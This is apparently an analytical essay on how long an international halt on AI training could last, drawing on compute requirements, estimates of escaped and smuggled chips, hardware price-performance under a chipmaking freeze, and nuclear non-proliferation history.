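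A more basic objection is that evolution did much of the brain's training. The usual reply is that lifetime learning is the better analogy for training a model. That seems right for the compute used in a single training run by someone who already has a learning method as good as the brain's, but a hidden project would first have to find one. Another commenter expected superintelligence to take orders of magnitude more than 10^26 FLOP, and further orders of magnitude for the failed designs that researchers would try along the way.

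In his earlier report on the brain for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computing speed would be enough for any task the brain can do, rather than the minimum needed. He compares this to looking at an old bridge to judge whether one has enough bricks for a new one. Engineers might need fewer bricks with a better design, or more if they don't understand how the old bridge stands up.

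The lowest figure, 10^20 FLOP, or 27 H100-hours, comes from a commenter who thought that might be enough compute to build superintelligence but gave no calculation. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

At the higher end, Forethought assumes that training an AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company takes 10^28 FLOP. This assumption is part of what Forethought calls a "very toy calculation", so the number has no more support than the commenter's, but it is a useful example of what people who expect a large requirement have in mind.

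The table shows what each view implies for two actors, using the MIRI team's assumption of 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

| FLOP needed | Basis | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | A commenter's guess | 1.7 hours | 10 seconds |
| 10^23 | Lifetime learning at Byrnes's speed for the brain | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | Lifetime learning at the usual speed | 2 years | 28 hours |
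| 10^28 | Forethought's assumption | 20,000 years | 32 years |
| 10^30 | Low end of the range implied by Epoch AI's 2023 model | 2 million years | 3,200 years |

The brain-based figures are estimates of what may be possible with much better methods than today's. The two largest are based on present or recent methods. Someone who puts the requirement at 10^24 and someone who puts it at 10^28 may therefore disagree only about how soon researchers will find the better methods. On the first day of a halt, the requirement is closer to the larger figures, unless a hidden project already knows something that the AI companies do not.

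### How low the requirement could fall

The compute requirement cannot fall forever. Forethought notes that no method will get a top expert's performance out of a basic calculator. If the 10^28 FLOP training run it assumes produces an AI equal to a human expert, training is about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude, which would put the requirement for expert-level AI between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP once training matched human efficiency.

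Forethought then lists reasons to think that AI could learn better than people do.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10× to 100,000× |
| Study of relevant material only | 3× to 10× |
| Better explanations and examples | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits, such as slow signals | 3× to 100× |
| The best of the variation between people | 3× to 10× |
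| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
| Copies that share their internal states instead of talking | 3× to 10× |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the distance to human efficiency gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

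Subtracting all 16 orders of magnitude from 10^28 would be a mistake. Forethought treats the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning as room for a more capable AI on the same compute, and does not claim that an equally capable AI could need that much less. Several items in the table, such as better teamwork between copies, would do little to reduce the compute needed for training.

The largest item is an exception. A scaling law for language models suggests training on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the model. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses and takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, if it processes one each second. By that standard the brain is far too large for its data, and a calculation that Forethought cites finds that a smaller model trained on more data could match it with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. That would cut 10^24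 to about 3×10^19, close to the commenter's 10^20. But the brain works differently from a language model, and Forethought warns that it may follow another rule.

Forethought says that its estimate includes "a fair amount of guesswork" and calls the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty. The historical evidence shows much smaller gains, and the best example Forethought gives is a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years. Epoch AI's 2023 model also included a limit on progress in methods, again from an internal poll. The model's settings imply a median limit about five orders of magnitude beyond the methods of 2023, with an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12.

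A floor on the compute a dangerous system needs would help a halt only against actors too small to reach it. Suppose the requirement starts at 10^28 FLOP and stops falling at 10^24. It would reach that floor in 8.4 years if efficiency tripled annually, or in about 23 years if efficiency grew 50% a year. A person with one H100 would then still need 32 years for a training run, but someone with 100 would need four months, and inspectors would struggle to find a site of that size. If the floor is near 10^20, one chip is enough. So a floor makes an indefinite halt more plausible only if it is well above the level that human learning suggests.

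### If a dangerous system already exists

All these figures concern training from scratch. If someone has already trained a dangerous system when the halt begins, an actor who obtains its weights needs only enough chips to run it. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more invasive measures than those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. These researchers expect the same problem with an AI that can do much of the work of AI development, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

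The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on thirteen H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is fewer than the 16 that anyone could keep undeclared. Byrnes gives an 85% chance that one high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 would be enough for human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or better. If human-level AI needs as little computing speed as he thinks, authorities that had to control inference would have to control home computers.

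Further training could also make an existing model dangerous. The draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but that governments can prevent large modifications. The chip rules protect this cap less well than the main ceiling, since 16 undeclared H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, compared with two years for 10^24. If a single 10^23 FLOP run would make an existing model dangerous, the starting requirement in the duration formula would be 10^23 FLOP, however much compute had gone into the original training.

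It is also uncertain how close existing models are to being dangerous. When it explained its thresholds, MIRI noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also thought AI could plausibly carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years, and cited OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An agreement that took effect one to two years after the draft would begin four to sixteen months before that date. If OpenAI met its target early, or the agreement came late, limits on training would no longer be enough.

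## How many chips would escape control, and how firmly the rules would be enforced

At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, 32,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous system needs no more than that, a halt fails from the start unless the authorities keep every actor below about 32,000 chips. The world has several hundred times that many, and the number has been roughly tripling every year.

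### Where the chips are

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installing them takes weeks or months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents by peak speed on paper, and real performance can differ.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI expects growth in 2026 to be similar to 2025, when the stock tripled, though it also gives a rough range of two- to threefold. At those rates, the stock would now be between 34 and 47 million.

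A few companies own most of the chips. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) held 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held about a quarter.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips depend on what they count. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14%, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11%, measured in electric power instead of speed. In a halt, inspectors in other countries would have to deal with the rented chips, while China would be responsible for finding the smuggled ones.

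The American and Chinese governments could reach about three quarters of the stock through their own companies. They might still need other countries' help, because American companies often build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips but not where they are. The remaining quarter, nearly five million chips, belongs to smaller cloud firms, Elon Musk's xAI and many other buyers.

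No complete breakdown of AI chips by size of site exists. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together held about 550,000. These three sites had about as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned. Barnett's claim that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power is hard to check, because Epoch AI's data on individual large sites cover only a minority of the stock. The number of chips at small sites, where they would be hardest to find, is therefore poorly known.

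Inspectors would also have to look beyond the leading AI developers. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five largest developers at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the total in use. Companies used much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements or to serve other cloud customers, but those chips could presumably train models too.

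### Why the number matters more than the share

Barnett's point about absolute numbers implies that even if the authorities find 99% of the chips, the remaining 1% could be enough. The table extends the earlier 1% example to other shares of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, again assuming that one actor controls all the chips the authorities miss.

| Share missed | Chips | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
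|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6×10^26 | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6×10^27 | 83 minutes | 8 weeks |
| 5% | 1 million | 3×10^28 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Even the smallest leftover stock of chips is more than 600 times what an actor needs to exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a year. The ceiling can constrain legal developers, but a government that has hidden 20,000 chips can ignore it. To illustrate the bottom row, Epoch AI says that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

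To keep every actor below 10^27 FLOP a year, the authorities would have to find 99.84% of the chips if a single actor held all the others. If training efficiency then tripled every year for three years, 1,200 chips could do what 32,000 did at the start, and the authorities would need to have found 99.994%.

Many owners would share the chips that escape control, and a university with 50 unregistered chips does not add to a state's secret project. The table therefore gives the worst case for each share of escaped chips, in which one owner holds them all. That owner could keep them at several sites, since a training run can span more than one.

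The most optimistic published figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, which reports that the AI Futures Project expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. That would leave 300,000 of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 unlocated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, the authorities would have to find more than half of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5%, even if they located every other chip.

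That is possible. The smuggled chips evaded a rule that China opposed, and a Chinese government that wanted a halt could search for them at home with powers that American officials lack. But the estimate suggests that a halt that began tomorrow would probably miss more than 1.5% at first.

### What each year of delay adds

If the authorities always miss the same share of chips, the number they miss grows as fast as the stock. One per cent of the stock was 200,000 chips at the end of 2025. If the stock keeps tripling each year, one per cent will be 600,000 at the end of 2026 and 1.8 million a year later. *AI 2040* assumes slower growth, to a stock of 200 million chips at the start of 2029, but the number missed would still more than double each year.

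Delaying a halt also lowers the compute that a dangerous system needs. In the earlier case of a hidden project with 100,000 H100s and a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, a halt that slows efficiency growth to 50% a year would hold for 14.2 years. If governments waited a year, and both the number of hidden chips and training efficiency tripled, it would hold for 8.8 years. After a second such year, it would hold for 3.4 years. Half of the loss comes from the extra chips and half from better training methods.

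The share of chips that authorities miss may change as well. By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggling to China grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, about as fast as the world's stock of chips. But the five big American companies own a rising share of that stock, and their chips should be the easiest to register. Barnett warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips before it starts. A long public negotiation could therefore increase the number of chips that escape control, even if chip sales slowed.

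Epoch AI notes that spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, but each year of delay would matter less than in the example.

### How quickly hidden chips wear out

MIRI expects outsiders' chip stocks to shrink because chips both become obsolete and break down. Obsolescence matters much less in a halt, since an old chip is obsolete only when a rival can buy a better one. The shrinkage therefore depends mainly on how many chips fail, and estimates of that are poor.

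Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are controversial. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. IFP, an American think tank, finds that past generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Companies probably stopped mainly because newer chips were cheaper to run, so four years is a poor guide to when chips fail. The participant in the *AI 2040* discussion who thought most chips break after about five years gave no source.

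The next table is again for the project with 100,000 H100s and a requirement of 10^30 FLOP. The assumptions are that a constant share of the chips fails each year and that the project can't replace any.

| Chips that fail each year | Half are left after | Halt holds if efficiency grows 50% a year | Halt holds if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.2 years | 5.2 years |
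| 5% | 13.5 years | 16.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 19.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 13% | 5 years | 21.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 31.6 years | 6.6 years |

As in the earlier thousandfold example, wear adds years to the halt only if the halt has already slowed research. If a third of the chips failed each year while efficiency grew by 50%, the two effects would cancel out and the project would never catch up. This assumes a constant failure rate, but failures may become more common as chips age. A project could also run its chips less to make them last longer, but would then get less research done.

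In this case, assuming that chips typically last five years, instead of ignoring wear, adds about seven years to the expected length of a halt. Nobody in the debate seems to have measured how long chips last. Cloud companies must have good records of how often their chips fail, and publishing them would settle much of the question.

### Four assumptions about enforcement

Enforcement requires more than finding chips. Estimates of how long a halt could hold also depend on assumptions about how soon governments would notice a violation, how quickly they would act, and what they would do about countries that never joined. The table lists each side's assumptions.

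| Assumption | People who expect a long halt | People who doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missed | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (AI Futures Project, for China) | A rogue actor has a hundredth to a tenth of the leading company's compute (Carlsmith) |
| Noticing a violation | Inspection within 24 hours of a credible concern (MIRI); less than a 10% chance that China's project succeeds unseen (AI Futures Project) | The American and Chinese governments could each run a secret project without the other knowing |
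| Responding | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, then seizing or disabling hardware (MIRI) | Governments would not take the steps required, however frightened they were |
| Countries outside | No new chips, economic pressure and, if necessary, force (MIRI) | Some would profit from refusing, as tax havens do (Matthew Barnett) |

The two sides differ least on how many chips would escape control. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Carlsmith's rogue actors, with 1% to 10% of that, would have had between 17,000 and 170,000. That is 0.1% to 0.9% of the world's stock, well inside the range quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*. His shorter estimate therefore doesn't come from expecting more chips to escape.

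The chance of discovering a project depends on how long it has to stay hidden. The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 10% is the chance that a project needing fourteen years finishes unseen. A constant 15% chance of discovery each year would produce this figure if nothing else could stop the project. At the same rate, a project with the median 1.5 million chips, which might need only six years, would have a 38% chance of finishing unseen, and one that needed three years would have a 61% chance. Inspections therefore offer much more protection against a small, slow project than against one that begins close to its goal, although larger projects are probably also easier to find.

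There is little evidence on what the yearly chance of detection would be. To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips had been detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so the 25% includes chips that had already reached China. In a halt, finding chips after they have arrived may be too late.

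The more chips escape control, the faster governments must respond. A project with 200,000 chips needs eight weeks for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's 24-hour inspections would be quick enough, but only if someone already suspected the site. Sanctions would almost certainly be too slow at that stage. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent for sanctions, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Sanctions would have a better chance if governments discovered the project during the years of research before its final run, so MIRI's plan probably works best against projects that are still far from that run.

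Countries outside the agreement could become a larger problem than hidden chips. *Europe 2031* projects that countries other than the United States, China and those in Europe will hold about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. Developers have announced almost 24 gigawatts of large data centres in six of these countries, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so one gigawatt runs about 700,000 H100s, more than the 500,000 chips of the secret project in *AI 2040*. A country that refused to join could run a one-gigawatt site openly.

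Some of these sites may never open, and American companies may own much of the hardware in others. MIRI says countries with very many chips have to be members, and it expects most of them to agree because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse. Both positions seem reasonable given where chips are now, but they become harder to defend with each gigawatt-scale site that opens in a country that might not join.

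Pressure of this kind would not work on the two governments that lead the agreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked what would happen if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on very little hardware and both governments knew about it. Each could then use the method in secret, and the deal would last only if both feared losing control of AI enough to hold back even while suspecting the other of cheating. The commenter thought this would be much harder to achieve than a deal that each side can check. Inspections can make up for a lack of trust only while a dangerous project needs more chips than a government could hide.

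## How fast computing would get cheaper if leading-edge chipmaking were frozen

A project outside the authorities' control that can still buy hardware gets more computing for its money every year. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing speed each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its previous estimate was about 37%. A tenfold gain in computing speed per dollar takes 5.8 years at 49% and 7.3 years at 37%, but nearly 40 years at the 6% that Rahman assumed for a strict halt.

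The table applies the duration formula to an actor that starts with a thousandth of the compute it needs and whose budget grows 3% a year.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Tenfold gain takes | Halt holds if efficiency grows 50% a year | Halt holds if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 4.5 years | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 49% | 5.8 years | 8.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 37% | 7.3 years | 9.2 years | 4.8 years |
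| 6% | 40 years | 14.0 years | 5.8 years |
| None | Never | 15.9 years | 6.1 years |

Slowing the gain from 49% to 6% adds 5.7 years to the halt if research has also slowed, but only 1.3 years if training efficiency still triples annually. Whether 6% is realistic depends on which past gains would continue under a freeze.

### What the yearly figure measures

Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. It measures speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't in itself make a chip count as faster. The speeds are the makers' peak figures.

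Computing per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A three-year average that includes one change of generation could easily mislead, but a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

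Other estimates are somewhat lower. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Epoch AI), which covers 2006 to 2021, estimates that computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for all GPUs (33% a year) and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning (40% a year). *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a still lower rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Speed grew 68.7% a year and launch prices 22.7%, which implies that speed per dollar grew 37% a year. A rate of 30% to 50% a year therefore seems well supported for a world without a freeze.

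### Where the gains came from

Chips get faster when makers fit more transistors (tiny switches) onto them and when designers use those transistors better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the two effects. They used the data sheets of about 2,600 processors to model how fast a chip should be, given its transistors and power supply. They then estimated the contribution of better design by dividing a chip's measured gain by the gain the model predicts.

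Better design contributed little to the gains in graphics chips. Frame rates in video games rose 13- to 16-fold between the chip generations of 2006 and 2016, and design accounted for a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times faster for their size, with transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and design for a factor of 1.7. Design gains were larger for neural networks running on reprogrammable chips, at up to sixfold, but that field was new, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected its gains to level off. In their data, moving a task to a more specialised kind of chip brings one large gain, and later gains come mostly from better transistors.

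AI chips had a large gain of this kind from 2017, when Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic with raising speed roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives a growth rate of 36% a year, excluding the gains from tensor cores. Compared with the 68.7% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, this suggests that tensor cores and new number formats supplied about two-fifths of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale, though this share is rough because the two figures cover different sets of chips.

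Chips have also become faster by using shorter numbers, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress named after its chief executive, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues think this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, because only two halvings remain between four bits and one.

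Memory per dollar has improved much more slowly than peak speed per dollar. The fastest GPUs gained about 30% a year in both memory size and access speed, but only 5.8% and 5.6% a year per dollar. Training spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so the growth in peak speed per dollar probably overstates how much cheaper training has become.

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, leaving out tensor cores. They found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress. They expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores to stop growing around 2033, with an overall range of 2027 to 2035. They forecast only speed, and told a reader that they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

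If they are right, a freeze that began in 2028 would prevent only two to five more years of progress, or a factor of 2.2 to 7 at 49% a year. *The pace of progress 4 years later* disagrees, arguing that supposed physical limits often greatly understate how far transistors could shrink, and that TSMC's 2-nanometre process is already in high-volume production. If so, progress would otherwise have continued for longer, and a freeze would prevent more of it.

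### If production continues without new generations

The mildest freeze would stop new chip designs but let factories keep making current ones. The H100's price is a useful guide to this case. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the H100 computing a dollar could buy rose about 8% a year.

By the end of that period, competition from better chips was pushing down the H100's price, and a freeze would remove that competition. But buyers were also competing for scarce chips, which probably kept the price up. The 6% rate began as an assumption, but it seems reasonable for this kind of freeze and matches the rate Epoch AI measured before Blackwell arrived.

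Some larger gains would still be possible. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) argues that once transistors stop shrinking, manufacturers will replace their equipment less often and transistors will become much cheaper. This is plausible, since factories would have longer to pay off their machines, but the paper gives no figure for how much prices would fall.

Buyers could also switch to the best chips that already exist. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4×10^12 bit-operations a second on average, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6×10^12, or 2.6 times as much. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because the TPU figure is based on what Google pays to have the chip made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes a high profit margin. If competition brought the price of computing down to the TPU's level for everyone,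 the one-off gain would shorten the 14-year halt by about two years.

The supply of computing power would keep growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total speed of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a little under half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If spending kept growing at its current pace and computing per dollar grew only 6% a year, the total speed of newly sold chips would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. Even without better chips, inspectors would have more chips to track each year.

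### If leading-edge factories close

A stricter freeze would close the factories that make the smallest transistors and leave older factories running. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for smaller transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares AI chips of the same size made with different processes. The last column here is the article's estimate of speed divided by the price of the silicon wafer the chips are cut from.

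| Process | Wafer price | Cost per transistor | Speed on language models | Speed per dollar of wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The speeds come from a simple model, which assumes that a chip running a language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for data from memory and 10% on other delays. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster but doesn't shorten the wait for data, because memory speed does not depend on the size of the chip's transistors. The whole task therefore speeds up at most 2.9 times. For the same reason, memory makers could keep improving their products after a freeze on leading-edge processors, unless the freeze also covered memory.

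By this estimate, the silicon in a 3-nanometre chip gives only about a tenth more speed per dollar than the silicon in a 12-nanometre one. But a buyer also pays for memory, packaging, servers and electricity, and needs up to 2.9 times as many of the older chips for the same work. Losing the leading edge would therefore multiply the cost of computing by between 1.1 and about 3. At the slow rates, a tripling would add a little over two years to a halt, but only against actors who had to buy new chips, not those who already had leading-edge ones.

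Better chip designs could recover much of the loss. *Defying Moore* describes a simulated 12-nanometre chip called Galileo, which drops features AI doesn't need and moves data around more efficiently. Across a standard set of AI tasks, one version trained models 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, despite being 40% smaller. A larger version was 1.1 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100.

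These results come from simulations of a single chip, and the larger version was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the task in the set most like training a modern language model. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which Galileo could also adopt. The simulated chip has 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which would be a serious handicap for large models, and the need for new software would be another significant hurdle. Even so, old factories could plausibly produce something close to an H100, which was the leading AI chip in 2023.

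After that one-off gain, designs would probably improve slowly. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a design gain of up to 1.6-fold over ten years for graphics chips, which is at most 5% a year. AI methods may still change enough to allow another large gain, as they did for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research into better AI chips would make that less likely.

### If nobody makes AI chips

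If AI chip production stopped completely, buyers would be left with second-hand chips. Rahman calls the A100 inexpensive and plentiful, and in his simulations it was often the best chip for someone spreading a training run over many small sites. But old chips are cheap today partly because new ones are still being made. Without new ones, their prices would probably rise as the stock wore out. If prices rose 10% a year, the halt estimated to last 14 years would last about 20.

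This assumes that buyers have no good substitute, but a ban might cover data-centre chips and not gaming chips. GPUs of all kinds improved by 33% a year in the 2006–2021 data, close to the 40% for those used in machine learning. If gaming chips kept improving at 33% a year, the halt would hold for about 9.6 years instead of 14. That calculation treats a gaming chip as equal to an AI chip of the same speed, but gaming chips use slower, cheaper memory, and linking thousands of them for one training run is difficult. The true figure is probably between 9.6 and 14 years.

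Phones and laptops matter mainly because their makers also pay for smaller transistors. In the earlier edition of *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the chip with the most tightly packed transistors was Apple's M1, a personal computer processor. If factories kept shrinking transistors for such products, makers of gaming chips and anyone who later resumed making AI chips would benefit. A freeze on AI chips alone would therefore hold back price-performance much less than a freeze on the leading-edge factories.

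### Building a supply without the leading suppliers

A state that could no longer buy chips might make its own. China is the closest test case. American rules introduced in 2022 restrict its access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making 7-nanometre chips and the software for designing them. Yet within a year SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3-nanometre chip would be only 1.45 times as fast as a 7-nanometre chip at running language models. Epoch AI's sales data include three Chinese-designed AI chips, two from Huawei and one from Cambricon.

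Supplying such chips seems to have been the harder problem. Between early 2024 and autumn 2025, buyers spent about $18 billion on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American rules. It offered only about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Chinese companies might have wanted it for its memory or for Nvidia's software, but purchases on this scale suggest that Chinese factories could not make enough good alternatives.

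China was also never fully cut off, since it could still buy weaker chips and smugglers brought in stronger ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chips subject to American export controls were 23.6 times as fast as the best that companies could export freely, and that recently proposed changes would reduce that ratio to 3.5. A state under a worldwide halt would get no such help, so China's record may make rebuilding look easier than it would be.

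How long a state would take to make its own AI chips depends mostly on what it starts with. The MIRI team roughly estimates a decade or more for a country that has lost its chips and its factories. A country that still has working 12- or 7-nanometre factories could move much faster. *Defying Moore* gives a typical time of about 18 months from a detailed design to a working chip. If reaching volume production takes another year or two, such a country might have its own AI chips in about three years. It would not need to match the machines that only ASML can build, because a dangerous training run requires a certain amount of compute, whatever the size of the transistors.

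Few wafers are required. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 85 chips of Galileo's larger size. If about 40 of them worked, a factory could make 500,000 chips a year from roughly 1,000 wafers a month. Large factories process tens of thousands a month.

The hidden project with 100,000 H100s and a requirement of 10^30 FLOP would need 14.2 years if training efficiency grew by 50% a year. If its government's factory began to supply 500,000 chips a year after three years, and each matched an H100, the project would succeed after about seven years. A shortage of memory could delay it considerably, since each of these chips needs four stacks of the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Slower graphics memory would be easier to obtain, but would waste much of the chips' speed.

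Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the factory, because it would need specialised equipment, materials and staff, and the MIRI draft would put every chip factory under monitoring. The seven-year figure is therefore most relevant to a country that builds openly because it never joined the agreement or has left it.

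## How long past regimes kept nuclear and other technologies from spreading

Most estimates of how long an AI halt could hold come from models and arithmetic. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, and their record is a useful check on those estimates. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case.

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

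The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine doesn't measure what controls achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his figures described what might happen if the negotiations failed. Fear of proliferation also led governments to adopt policies that helped prevent it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that civilian nuclear programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly, largely because of such policies.

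An AI halt would also be held to a stricter standard, because it ends as soon as one actor outside its control succeeds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, took effect in 1970. India, which had declined to join, tested a nuclear device in 1974. By the standard for an AI halt, the treaty held for four years. It held much longer among its members. North Korea, which joined in 1985 and left in 2003, carried out its first successful test in 2009, 39 years after the treaty took effect.

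The treaty was "more signal than barrier" in its early years, according to the history website Bunk, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with weapons programmes stayed out. MIRI's draft would include inspections from the start, but countries that refused to join would pose the same problem.

### How long weapons projects took

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen of them launched weapons programmes (another published summary of the paper gives sixteen), and ten acquired weapons. South Africa later gave its weapons up, leaving nine nuclear-armed states today.

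In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans measured how long 17 projects took to get from the decision to build a bomb to the first successful test, or to the deployment of an untested weapon.

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Time to success | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to 1964 | 7 | 7 | 3 to 15 years, about 7 on average | None |
| 1970 to 2001 | 10 | 3 | 5, 18 and 29 years, about 17 on average | 6, after 6 to 33 years |

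The remaining project was Iran's, which had run for 26 years without producing a bomb when Hymans compiled the data. He warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide their nuclear work, but says the other available lists show the same trend.

The early projects ran for a combined 53 years and succeeded seven times, a rate of 13% a year. The later ones ran for a combined total of about 159 years and succeeded three times, or 2% a year, and governments abandoned them at twice that rate. The secret Chinese project in *AI 2040* needs fourteen years. Six of the seven early projects had a bomb within fourteen years of starting, but only one of the ten later projects did.

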